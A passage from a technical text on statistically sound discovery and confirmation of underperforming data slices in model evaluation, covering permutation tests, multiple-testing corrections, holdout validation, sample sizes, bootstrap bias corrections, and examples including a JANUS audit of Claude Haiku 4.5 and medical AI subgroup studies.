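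A size penalty works more gradually. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) multiplies a slice's performance gap by the slice's size raised to a power that the user chooses. A power of zero ignores size, and a power of one heavily favours large slices. A power of one half roughly cancels the extra noise in small slices, because noise shrinks with the square root of size. In the earlier example of 90 large slices and 10 small ones, a power of one half cuts how often a small slice ranks first from 81% to about 14%, close to the 10% of slices that are small. Konforti and colleagues instead multiply a slice's score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's size and τ is a setting. This lowers the scores of very small slices and barely affects large ones.

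These penalties make the ranking fairer, but they don't remove the optimism in the top slice's failure rate.

### Testing one slice by shuffling

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a slice as bad as the one observed. For a single slice in the running example, it works like this:

1. Keep the 50 prompts in the slice fixed.
2. Shuffle the failure marks at random among all 5,000 prompts.
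3. Count how many failures land in the slice.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of shuffles with at least as many failures as the slice really had.

That share is the p-value. For a slice with 11 failures out of 50, when 10% of all prompts fail, it is about 0.009.

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value the test can support. Siegl and colleagues use 1,000 random subsets of the same size as the slice, so their smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. If no subset matches the slice, the plain share gives a p-value of zero, which passes any correction. The usual fix is to add one to both the count of matching subsets and the number of shuffles. An evaluator with 100 slices will also want at least 10,000 shuffles, because the corrections below depend on p-values of around 0.001.

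Shuffling also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 50 prompts are 10 questions, each worded 5 ways, and that all versions of a question pass or fail together. The slice then reaches 15 failures whenever 3 of the 10 questions fail, which happens 7% of the time at a true failure rate of 10%. A test that shuffles prompts individually would put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The evaluator should shuffle whole questions, keeping all versions of each one together.

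### Testing the worst slice against the whole search

The p-value of 0.009 is correct for a slice the evaluator chose in advance, but far too small for the worst of 100 slices.

The max-T rule (T stands for "test statistic") corrects this by applying the same selection to the shuffled data. After each shuffle, the evaluator scores every slice in the candidate family and records only the highest score. The worst slice in the real data must exceed most of these recorded scores. In the running example, at least one slice reaches 11 failures in about 60% of shuffles, so 11 failures are no evidence of a weakness. Requiring 13 failures keeps the chance of any false finding below 10%, and requiring 14 keeps it below 5%.

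When slices differ in size, the score has to account for that, or the smallest slices will have the highest score in most shuffles. The rule needs no adjustment for overlapping slices. Their scores rise and fall together in the shuffles because they share prompts, so they raise the highest score less than separate slices would.

The same idea extends to families of slices that nobody can count. For a tree, a box or a cluster, the evaluator reruns the entire search on each shuffled dataset and records the score of the slice it returns. If the search can draw a tight boundary around errors scattered at random, the shuffled scores will be high too. This method takes a lot of computing, and it only works if the whole search is automatic. If a person looked at the failures and then chose the wording or moved a boundary, the evaluator can't repeat that step a thousand times.

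### Reporting several slices with Benjamini–Hochberg

Max-T limits the chance of even one false finding. An evaluator who plans to investigate 20 slices can probably tolerate one or two false ones, and would miss fewer real weaknesses by controlling the false discovery rate instead. Cherian and Candès similarly argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model treats it fairly.

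The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m slices from smallest to largest. It compares the k-th p-value with kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate the evaluator will accept. It then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below kq/m and reports the first k slices.

With 100 slices and a rate of 10%, the first limit is 0.001, the second 0.002, and so on. The table gives p-values from the binomial distribution with a true rate of 10%.

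| Failures out of 50 | p-value | Chance that at least one of 100 identical slices gets this many | Slices with at least this many failures needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0094 | 61% | 10 |
| 12 | 0.0032 | 28% | 4 |
| 13 | 0.0010 | 10% | 2 |
| 14 | 0.0003 | 3% | 1 |

A slice needs 14 failures to pass if it is the only finding. With 13, its unrounded p-value is 0.001005, which just misses the limit. The shuffling test gives about 0.00094, which would just pass, so a result this close to the limit deserves little weight either way. A slice with 11 failures passes only if at least nine other slices also have at least 11. Chance alone would produce about one such slice, so finding ten suggests that most are real.

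The procedure requires the total number of candidate slices. If an evaluator searches 100 slices but applies the procedure only to the worst ten, the first limit becomes 0.01 and the slice with 11 failures passes. Overstating the number of candidates is a much smaller mistake. With 3,666 slices, the number HiBug2 produced in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a lone finding in a slice of 50 would need 16 failures to pass instead of 14.

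Overlapping slices have correlated p-values, which the procedure's original guarantee doesn't cover. Cherian and Candès proved that the guarantee still holds in large samples when each outcome is a pass or a failure, if the comparison rate is known and no group is vanishingly small. Siegl and colleagues use a stricter version of the procedure, Benjamini–Yekutieli, which is valid under any kind of dependence. In the running example, it would raise the number of failures needed for a lone finding to 15. Siegl and colleagues also run their tests on data that the search didn't use, so they have fewer slices to correct for.

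### Alpha-investing in Slice Finder

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once. A user who explores slices interactively, asking for a few more or changing a threshold, doesn't know how many tests there will be. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008.

The evaluator starts with a budget of error probability, say 0.05, and uses part of it as the significance threshold for each test. If the threshold is 0.01 and a slice has a p-value of 0.03, the slice fails the test and the budget drops to about 0.04. If the next slice has a p-value of 0.004, it passes, which adds the usual 0.05 and brings the budget to about 0.09. Early successes therefore allow more testing later, while a run of failures uses up the budget and ends the search.

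The order of the tests matters a lot under this method. Slice Finder tests slices with fewer conditions first, then larger ones, on the assumption that most real weaknesses turn up early. It stakes its whole budget on each test, which, taken literally, means that the first slice to fail the test leaves no budget for testing the rest.

Slice Finder also weakens the protection by applying its effect-size threshold first, so that only slices that reach the threshold use up the budget. Both checks use the same outcomes, so the slices that reach the significance test are already the ones that look worst. In the running example, a threshold of 0.4, the value in several of Chung and colleagues' experiments, lets through only slices with 13 or more failures. Slice Finder's significance test gives such a slice a p-value of about 0.007, so it passes even with a starting budget of 0.01. At least one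 of the 100 identical slices passes in about 10% of discovery sets, which is ten times the 1% rate of false findings an evaluator might assume.

Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Benjamini–Hochberg and with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error equally among all tests. They report slightly more accurate slices for alpha-investing, but their account of the false discovery rates contradicts itself. Alpha-investing has the clearer advantage of working when the number of tests isn't known in advance. An evaluator can keep that advantage and avoid the problem above by deducting from the budget for every slice measured, or by filtering on support, which doesn't depend on the outcomes.

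### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

A test only indicates whether a slice does worse than some reference rate. Cherian and Candès's audit also gives each group a lower limit on how much worse it does. These limits hold for all groups simultaneously, so an evaluator can pick the worst group after seeing the results and its limit is still valid.

The method resembles max-T but uses bootstrap resamples of the data instead of shuffles. In each of several hundred resamples, the auditor measures how far each group's result moves from its observed value and records the largest movement. Subtracting the 95th percentile of these largest movements from each observed result gives a lower bound with 95% confidence.

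In a plain version of this, the results of very small groups would move so much that every group would get a huge correction. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each movement by group size. Above a minimum share of the data, 1% in their examples, a group's correction is roughly proportional to its usual standard error. Below that share, the correction grows much faster as groups shrink, and a group with 0.5% of the data gets a correction about 2.8 times as wide as the standard-error rule would give. Each slice in the running example holds exactly 1% of the prompts, so it just meets the minimum. If the resampling reproduced the noise in that example perfectly, a 90% limit would subtract about 14 points, and the worst slice's 22% would become "at least 8%", which is true because the slice's real rate is 10%.

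The guarantee also covers infinite families of slices if they have a finite VC dimension, as all intervals and all rectangles do. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a family's slices can divide in every possible way. A search that could draw a boundary around any set of errors would not meet this condition.

In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès checked prediction ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used 4,000 examples to check the ranges on 1,275 intervals of the input variable. They could conclude with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1.

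The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations where the limits should all hold 90% of the time, they did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 examples, and 87% to 91% of the time with 800 or 1,600. In one simulation with 1,600 examples, scaling the limits by group size raised the share of truly low-error groups that the audit could certify from 38% to 74%.

To flag bad groups, Cherian and Candès switch to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In tests of an income model on Californian census data, they set a target false discovery rate of 10%, but the actual rate was at most 4.5% because most groups were well below the threshold for a flag and rarely crossed it by chance. On 6,781 COMPAS records, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. If there are infinitely many candidate groups,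 they recommend shortlisting groups on one half of the data and testing them on the other.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid resampling in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. To test whether a group's failure rate equals some value, their method finds the smallest change in the examples' weights that makes the weighted failure rate equal that value. If the weights have to change a lot, the value is implausible. In large samples, the size of this change follows a chi-square distribution, so the evaluator can calculate a p-value directly.

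In simulations with 2, 5 or 10 groups and at least 2,000 examples, their main method's 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap's. With 10 groups and 4,000 examples, the simulations took about 2 seconds with a simplified version of their method and 50 minutes with the bootstrap.

The accuracy comparison needs some caution because, with two groups, the bootstrap's coverage stayed near 90% even with 8,000 examples, which doesn't fit Cherian and Candès's proof or simulations. Part of the gap may come from how Tang and colleagues set up the comparison, which also used the version of the bootstrap without scaling for group size. Tang and colleagues' own method covers only finite families of groups, and its main version slows down quickly as groups are added. Its flagging guarantee applies only to groups that don't overlap.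 The method looks like a good replacement for the bootstrap for a few large categories, but the simulations don't show how it would perform on hundreds of overlapping slices.

### Why a slice that passes still looks too bad

Every test above reduces the number of false findings, but none changes the failure rate measured on the discovery set. A slice passes because its observed rate is high, so it is more likely to pass if chance raised that rate.

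Suppose one slice of 50 prompts is a real weakness, with a true failure rate of 20% compared with 10% for the rest of the data. The slice reaches the 14 failures needed for a lone finding in only 11% of discovery sets, and its observed failure rate in those sets averages 30%. If the requirement were 11 failures, the slice would pass in 42% of discovery sets, with an average observed rate of 25%. Stricter screening therefore removes more false slices but exaggerates the failure rates of the remaining real ones more.

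More data helps with both problems. A slice with 500 prompts and a true failure rate of 20% would almost always pass the screen, and screening would add almost nothing to its measured failure rate. But evaluators usually find weaknesses in much smaller slices.

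## Confirming a slice on held-out examples

An evaluator can get a failure rate that selection hasn't inflated by measuring the slice on examples that the search never used. The order of the work matters:

1. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set before looking at any outcomes.
2. Keep related examples, such as two wordings of one question, on the same side.
3. Search the discovery set, then write down a fixed rule for each slice that goes forward.
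4. Measure those slices on the holdout set once.
5. Report the discovery rate and the holdout rate together, whatever the holdout shows.

### Splitting the examples

The split comes first because reading through the failures gives an evaluator hunches about which prompts are hard. If one of those hunches becomes a slice, the holdout outcomes have influenced the search, even if the search program never used them. In JANUS, a procedure for auditing language models by Repantis and colleagues, an evaluator may use past errors to think of properties worth testing, but only errors on examples outside both the discovery and holdout sets. They also choose cut points without looking at errors. For example, a question counts as long if it has more words than the median question in the discovery set, and the same word count then applies to the holdout set.

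Splitting the data makes each slice's measured failure rate noisier. In the running example, an even split leaves only 25 prompts per slice for the search, so the worst of the 100 slices now has an average measured failure rate of 27% instead of 22%. On its 25 held-out prompts, that slice averages 10%, the true rate, but a single measurement has a standard error of 6 percentage points.

Those figures assume that the prompts are unrelated. Suppose instead that each slice holds 25 questions, each in two wordings, and that the model gets both wordings right or both wrong. If one wording of each question goes into each half, the worst slice averages 27% in both the discovery and holdout sets. The holdout seems to confirm a weakness that isn't there, because it repeats the questions that produced the chance finding.

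Both wordings therefore belong on the same side of the split, and so do prompts from one template or questions about one document. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues likewise divided a collection of skin-lesion images so that no patient appeared on both sides.

### Freezing the rule and measuring once

After the search, the evaluator writes each slice as a rule that someone else could apply without knowing the model's results. The model version, the grader and the number of runs per prompt should stay fixed from this point.

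Some clusters can't meet this requirement. The original version of Domino forms clusters using the images' correct labels and the model's predictions, which together reveal the model's errors. Whether a new image joins a cluster can therefore depend on whether the model got it wrong, so a high failure rate on new images partly reflects how they were assigned. Bissoto and colleagues removed the labels so that the tool would work on unlabelled data, which also fixes most of this problem.

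With the rule frozen, the holdout rate needs no correction. Write s for the slice that the discovery set produced. Then

E[holdout rate of s | discovery set] = true rate of s

where the average runs over possible holdout sets while the discovery set stays the same. The holdout outcomes had no influence on which slice became s, so s is like a slice that the evaluator picked in advance.

The equation holds for any search method, including trees, clusters and language-model descriptions, because it doesn't depend on the number of candidates, which can be impossible to count. It does require the holdout and discovery examples to come from the same population. If the discovery set contains last year's user prompts and the holdout set contains this month's, a lower failure rate on the holdout set may only mean that users now ask different things.

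Over many searches, the discovery failure rate minus the holdout failure rate averages to the optimism bias, which is a good reason to report both rates. For a single slice, the difference is noisy and can be negative. Pooling the two sets brings back part of the bias. For example, a slice with 22% failures on 50 discovery prompts and 10% on 50 new ones would have a pooled rate of 16%.

### How many held-out examples a slice needs

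Suppose the model fails 10% of the time overall, and the evaluator wants to know whether a slice fails 20% of the time. A common design accepts a 5% chance of confirming a slice whose true rate is only 10%, and a 20% chance of missing one whose true rate is 20%. The second condition is what statisticians call 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula:

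n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 10%, p₁ is 20%, z₁ is 1.645 (for the 5% risk) and z₂ is 0.842 (for 80% power). The cut-off for confirming a slice has to lie 1.645 standard errors above 10% and 0.842 standard errors below 20%, and n is the sample size at which both distances just fit into the 10-point gap:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

All 69 examples have to fall inside the slice. If the slice makes up 5% of the data, the holdout set needs about 1,400 examples. Even then, the number inside the slice will vary by about 8 either way, so it is safer to collect somewhat more.

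| True rate in the slice (10% elsewhere) | Examples inside the slice | Whole holdout, slice is 5% of data | Whole holdout, slice is 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 69 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 15% | 253 | 5,060 | 25,300 |

The formula treats failure counts as normally distributed, which makes 69 slightly too low. By the exact binomial calculation, a slice needs 12 failures out of 69 to be confirmed, and a slice with a true failure rate of 20% gets that many only 75% of the time. NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 10 examples. With 79 examples, the slice needs 13 failures, and the power is 82%.

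Testing several slices requires more held-out examples per slice. If an evaluator tests five and wants to keep the chance of any false confirmation to 5%, each slice can have at most a 1% chance of false confirmation and needs about 107 examples.

These sample sizes are large enough to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, but too small to estimate the rate precisely. With 14 failures out of 69 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 31%.

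### Sampling the slice directly

In the running example, each slice is 1% of the data, so a random holdout would need 6,900 prompts, but the evaluator has only 5,000 in total. More practically, the evaluator can collect 70 or 80 new prompts that fit the rule. For a 5% slice, this takes a twentieth as many model runs as a random holdout, and for a 1% slice, a hundredth as many.

The new prompts may not resemble the slice. Someone who writes prompts to match it after reading the failures will tend to imitate those failures, and the holdout failure rate will be too high. An evaluator with a large pool of ungraded inputs can avoid this by applying the slice's rule to the whole pool and drawing at random from the matches. The rule uses only the inputs, so the model has to answer only the sampled prompts.

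With a random holdout, the evaluator can test many slices at once, estimate how common each one is, and measure the failure rate outside the slice, which they need to calculate the lift.

### How the bias comes back

The holdout rate is unbiased only if the evaluator reports it whatever the result. If an evaluator reports only the slices that reach 12 failures out of 69, the reported rates are biased upward.

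| True rate | Chance of reaching 12 failures | Average holdout rate among slices that do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 18.5% |
| 15% | 34% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 75% | 22.0% |
| 30% | 99% | 30.1% |

A slice with no weakness and a slice that fails twice as often as the rest would both appear in the report with a failure rate of around 20%. The evaluator can still require 12 failures to call a slice confirmed, but should also report the holdout failure rates of the slices that didn't reach 12. The confirmed slices' rates will still be somewhat too high as a group, which matters most for slices that barely passed.

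Adjusting a slice after the holdout set fails to confirm it, then testing it again on the same set, does more damage because the holdout outcomes have helped to choose the slice. An evaluator who tries ten separate slices of 50 examples on the same holdout set and reports only the worst will get a failure rate of about 17% on average when every true rate is 10%, as in any other search over ten slices. An evaluator who fixes the ten slices in advance and reports all ten rates avoids this bias.

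Drawing a new split from the same outcomes doesn't help either. Repantis and colleagues repeated their analysis on 200 different splits of the same model answers. On MuSiQue, a public benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, 3 of the 200 splits confirmed at least one pattern. An evaluator who kept splitting until a pattern passed would eventually have found one to report. Repantis and colleagues use the repeated splits only to check how sensitive their results are to the split, not as independent confirmation.

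### The JANUS audit of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to the 160 table-lookup questions from earlier, 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2. They put about half of each group into the discovery set.

JANUS uses decoys to see how large a lift chance can produce. A decoy takes the yes/no labels of a real property and shuffles them among the discovery questions, so it covers as many questions as the property but has no connection to the errors. For any cut-off, JANUS then estimates how many of the passing properties are false:

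estimated false share = (share of decoys that pass × number of properties) / number of properties that pass

Suppose 10 of 200 decoys pass a cut-off, and so do 6 of 10 real properties. We would expect 5% of the ten properties, or half a property, to pass by chance, so the estimated false discovery rate is 0.5/6, about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is 10% or less. The actual rate may still be higher than 10%, partly because a limited number of decoys may not include every lift that chance can produce.

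Properties that pass go to the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if the same group still fails more often there, by at least 10 points, and both groups have enough questions. Repantis and colleagues fixed the 10-point minimum before they looked at the holdout errors.

On the table-lookup task, six of ten properties passed the discovery screen, and all six passed on the holdout set.

| Property of the question | Discovery lift (points) | Holdout lift (points) |
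|---|---|---|
| Three-lookup chain | +67 | +48 |
| Three-lookup chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Three-lookup chain, indirect question, confusable rows | +44 | +34 |
| Three-lookup chain, confusable rows | +27 | +42 |
| Three-lookup chain, tables flattened into text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

The three largest lifts shrank and the three smallest grew, as expected from regression to the mean. The average size fell only from 41 points to 38 because the true effects were large compared with the noise. The size of the drop also depends on the split. In a separate analysis with a different split, the average for six surviving properties fell from 46 points to 34.

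Five of the six properties in the table involve the three-lookup chain and share many of the same questions, so they are not five separate findings. In several of the errors, the model returned a key from partway along the chain, which suggests that it stopped too early. The sixth property had *fewer* failures, and Repantis and colleagues treat it as specific to this experiment.

None of the 7 MuSiQue properties or the 41 LongBench v2 properties passed the discovery screen. The LongBench v2 pattern for text dense in entity phrases came from the separate analysis, which used a simpler cut-off. The pattern's lift shrank in size from 0.36 to 0.05. Of the 34 properties in that analysis, 20 had a discovery lift of at least 10 points in either direction, but only this pattern also beat 95% of the decoys. Its p-value was 0.008 before a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all 34 properties and 0.28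 after.

The fall doesn't show that the true difference is zero. The holdout set had 58 questions, and about half of them would have had the property, so the holdout lift has a standard error of about 13 points. A true difference of 20 points could plausibly have produced a measured lift of 5.

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine on the same answers. On LongBench v2 it returned groups with failure rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% for all the questions. The 93% group combined a shorter document, a large overlap between question and document, and few entity phrases. An evaluator who saw only this output would probably start looking for a cause, even though JANUS had confirmed no pattern in the same answers. The two results don't contradict each other, because JANUS tested a list of single properties while SliceLine searched combinations. Repantis and colleagues present the groups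 as candidates, which may not hold up on new questions.

### False reports and missed weaknesses in JANUS

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern JANUS found was false. They measured missed weaknesses by simulating data of the same size in which one property raised the true failure rate above 40%.

| Audit | Any false pattern after discovery | Any false pattern after holdout | Real 5-point effect confirmed | Real 10-point effect confirmed | Real 15-point effect confirmed |
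|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The holdout check removed roughly two-thirds of the false reports. It didn't remove more because a 10-point minimum is a weak test with only 80 holdout questions. When half of those questions have the property, a property with no effect still shows a difference of at least 10 points in the required direction about 18% of the time.

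Using Benjamini–Hochberg in place of the decoys cut the chance of a false report after the holdout to between 1.4% and 1.6%, and it selected the same six table-lookup properties. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 also lowered the chance of a false report on LongBench v2, from 8.4% to 3.7%. An evaluator who can run ordinary permutation tests has little reason to prefer decoys.

Missed weaknesses are the bigger problem. For JANUS to confirm a single real pattern 80% of the time, the two groups' failure rates had to differ by 36 or 37 points on the table-lookup and MuSiQue settings, and by 46 or 47 on LongBench v2. The empty results on the two benchmarks are therefore almost no evidence against weaknesses of 5 to 15 points.

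Part of this comes from the 10-point minimum itself. For a property with a true lift δ and a required minimum c, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate size for the whole holdout set:

n ≈ [z² / (δ − c)²] × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

where p₁ and p₀ are the true failure rates inside and outside the slice, π is the slice's share of the examples, and z is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing. If half the questions have the property and the rates are 55% and 40%, the holdout needs about 280 questions. For a 12-point difference it needs about 1,700. A true difference of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time, however many questions there are. An evaluator who cares about 10-point weaknesses should therefore set the minimum well below 10.

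### When the description covers different examples

A slice can also fail for a reason largely unrelated to chance. The tool returns a cluster of examples, and a person writes a description of it that matches a different set of examples.

Johnson and colleagues asked each participant to describe a slice from its top 20 images and then mark which of those images fitted the description. On average, about 13 did, for both Domino and PlaneSpot. So about a third of the images that made the slice look bad didn't fit the participant's description of it.

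The description also applies to images outside the 20. Suppose a tool returns 20 photographs of stop signs that a model mostly missed, and 13 of them show snow. "The model misses stop signs in snow" covers every snowy photograph of a stop sign. If there are 300 of those and the model missed 30, its failure rate in snow is 10%, which may be no worse than in other weather. In that case, the tool collected images that the model got wrong, and some happened to show snow.

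Confirming the cluster on new images wouldn't catch this mistake, because that measures the failure rate on the cluster, not on snowy images in general. People can also name different slices after looking at the same cluster. For 30% of the two tools' clusters, the three participants named three different groups, each with its own failure rate.

Johnson and colleagues found 51% of descriptions correct, but even that figure may be too high. They drew the matching photographs from the same pool that the tools had searched, so the check may have included some of a slice's own images. The verdicts on individual descriptions are also uncertain, because a description could qualify with as few as 15 matching photographs, and accuracy measured on 15 images can have a standard error of 12 or 13 percentage points.

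The remedy is to fix the slice's written description instead of the cluster. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes marks the holdout examples that fit the description, and the evaluator then measures the failure rate on those. Johnson and colleagues wrote a labelling guide for this step that defined a match. Without a guide, the labeller has to decide borderline cases, such as whether slush counts as snow, so the slice isn't really fixed in advance.

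### Discovered subgroups in medicine

Drug trials have a poor record on this kind of check. Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, examined trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup. Only a minority of the claims had statistical support in the trial's own data, and researchers rarely tried to corroborate the ones that did. The difference didn't reappear in any of the five attempts, which are too few to say how often subgroup findings fail in general.

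Audits of medical AI also sometimes report subgroups without confirming them on held-out patients. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) searched 60,998 hospital stays for groups of patients whose deterioration a model predicted poorly. They reported 13 subgroups, the worst of which was 562 patients with anaemia and lung disease. The model scored 0.81 on this subgroup and 0.986 on all patients, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is chance. Both scores come from the data used in the search, and the subgroup's confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.84 doesn't account for the search having selected it. Every subgroup had more than 300 patients, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Subbaswamy and colleagues say they couldn't validate the subgroups on patients from outside the hospital network.

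Two other projects did use separate data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They formed 15 clusters on one set of images and measured the model's accuracy on 22,281 others. Accuracy was 61% in the worst cluster and 80% in the worst group based on recorded information, such as age or other diagnoses. Picking the worst cluster on the new images is itself a selection, but the smallest cluster had 223 images, so this could account for only about 4 points of the gap.

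The weakness on those X-rays is real but less informative than it sounds. The model answered "enlarged" for almost every image in the worst cluster, and about 61% of those patients did have an enlarged heart. The cluster mostly shows how often the model is right when it answers "enlarged".

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, come closest to the full procedure. They used records of 30,510 heart-attack patients from a large trial in the early 1990s. They used 20% of the patients to build six models of the risk of death, another 60% to search for subgroups in which the models did unusually well or badly, and the last 20% to measure the models' performance in those subgroups. They call the estimates from the search exploratory.

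The subgroups' results on the two sets were highly correlated, and dropping subgroups with fewer than 50 patients made the agreement more stable. Some instability is unavoidable, because a subgroup of 50 in the search data would have only about 17 patients in the final set. Enock (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, faced the same limit when looking for patients on whom clinical models disagree. A broad group of heart patients gave a clear signal, but smaller groups defined by combinations of characteristics gave uncertain ones.

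A high correlation is good evidence that subgroups with the largest errors in the search data also tend to have the largest errors in new patients, but it is much weaker evidence about how large those errors are. The correlation would have been perfect even if every subgroup's error had been exactly half as large in the new patients.

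## Estimating a slice's failure rate when data cannot be held out

Some evaluators can't hold out data, usually because failures are rare or grading is expensive. The sample-size formula in the previous section gives about 390 held-out examples inside the slice to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 2% background, compared with 69 to distinguish 20% from 10%. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to grade each output, 390 examples take 130 hours for one slice. Splitting the existing data requires no extra grading but weakens the search. At a 2% failure rate, 5,000 prompts contain about 100 failures, so a discovery set made from half of them has only about 50.

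The methods below use every graded example for both the search and the estimate, then calculate a correction for using the data twice. Each requires assumptions that a holdout estimate doesn't.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

The bootstrap correction treats the discovery set as the whole population. The evaluator draws new datasets from it and repeats the search on each one. Every slice's failure rate in the discovery set is known, so the evaluator can measure how much each repeated search overstates the rate of the slice it selects. Harrell's resampling correction uses the same idea for prediction models.

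1. Search the discovery set and note the returned slice and its failure rate.
2. Draw as many examples from the discovery set as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the whole search on this resample, including any minimum support, screening test or tie-breaking rule.
4. Take the failure rate of the slice it returns, and subtract the rate of that same slice in the discovery set.
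5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the rate in step 1.

If s is the original slice and s_b is the slice returned on resample b, then

corrected rate = observed(s) − average over b of [resample_b(s_b) − observed(s_b)]

In the running example, the slice with the most failures in a resample has about 14 out of 50 on average, while the same slice had about 9 in the discovery set. Subtracting this difference of 5 failures, or 10 percentage points, lowers the worst slice's average rate from 22% to about 12%, still above the true rate of 10%.

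The last 2 points remain because the discovery set is noisy. All 100 slices truly fail 10% of the time, but in the discovery set some fail 2% and others 20%. The slices at 2% almost never have the highest failure rate in a resample, so fewer slices have a realistic chance of ranking highest in each repeated search than in the original. The repeated searches therefore produce less optimism.

If the noise is normal and all slices have the same true failure rate, the correction misses 29% of the optimism. The resampled rates contain two equal layers of noise, one from the discovery set and one from the resampling, so the highest resampled rate is on average √2 times as far above the mean as the highest observed rate. Half of that distance comes from the resampling, and the correction removes only that half, which equals √2/2, or 71%, of the optimism. In the running example it misses only about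 17%, because resampling adds more noise to slices with high observed rates. Adding prompts to every slice shrinks the optimism, but the correction still misses 29% of it while the slices are tied.

León and Anderson prove a more general result for large samples. The correction removes most of the winner's curse, leaving a bias of about one standard error. It corrects too little when the leading candidates are nearly tied and can correct too much when they are well separated.

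### When the slices are nearly tied

An evaluator who wants the failure rate of the truly worst slice needs a different subtraction. Berman and colleagues subtract the amount by which the resample's highest rate exceeds the discovery set's highest rate. In the running example, that is 28% minus 22%, or 6 percentage points, so the estimate falls only to about 16%. They point out that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for the maximum when options are tied, so it doesn't converge to the right answer even with unlimited data.

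Guo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies*, describe a repair that extends an earlier method by Guo and He. Before picking the winner of a resample, they raise each candidate's resampled value by

(1 − n^(r − 0.5)) × (highest original value − this candidate's original value)

where n is the number of examples and r is a setting between 0 and 0.5. With 5,000 examples and r at 0.1, this closes 97% of each gap. A slice at 10%, when the highest is 22%, starts each resample at 21.6%. If the slices are truly tied, the adjustment puts them back close to a tie, and the repeated search produces about the right amount of optimism. The evaluator then averages how far the adjusted winner exceeds the original highest rate, and subtracts that average.

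The method also works in large samples when one candidate is truly ahead, because the remaining gap shrinks more slowly than the noise. Guo and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals then contain the true value at the stated rate and are no wider than necessary. The result holds for both the returned subgroup and the truly best one.

In a sample of ordinary size, the size of the correction depends heavily on r. With the settings above, a slice that is truly 30 points ahead would start each resample only 1 point ahead. That is less than the noise in a slice of 50, so the method would correct far too much. At r = 0.4, the same slice would start about 13 points ahead. Guo and colleagues choose r by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit.

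### Keeping the candidate family fixed

León and Anderson avoid rerunning the search. They give every example a random weight that averages 1 and apply the same weights to every candidate. For a failure rate, the weights shift slice g by

shift(g) = average over the slice of (weight − 1) × (outcome − observed rate of g)

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. They add each candidate's shift to its observed value, pick the winner again, and average the winners' shifts to estimate the optimism. Slices that share examples move together, as they would in a real resample. The same draws also give a confidence interval that allows for the search returning a different candidate.

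On data from a breast cancer trial, this took under 0.4 seconds for each of three search methods, while rerunning the full searches 1,000 times took between 72 seconds and 10 minutes.

This shortcut matches a full rerun only if the candidate family is a fixed list, such as every combination of up to two of these 16 conditions. A clustering tool doesn't provide a fixed list because it draws different clusters on each resample. An evaluator can still freeze the clusters found on the discovery set and correct for choosing the worst of them. But this correction leaves out the optimism from fitting the clusters to the errors, which may be the larger part of the total.

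The search must also rank candidates by the figure the evaluator will report. If a tool ranks clusters by some other score, León and Anderson's solution is to re-rank its candidates by the reported figure. The list must include candidates that failed the screen, since they might have passed with a different draw.

Simulated trials tested the correction with a treatment that had no effect on one group of patients and helped everyone else. Three methods searched for a harmed group. The hazard ratio measured the treatment's effect by comparing how fast patients had a bad event with and without it, so 1 means no effect.

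| Search method | Error in the uncorrected estimate | Error after the fast correction | Share of trials in which it wrongly reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest search (fixed list) | +63% | −7% | 66% |
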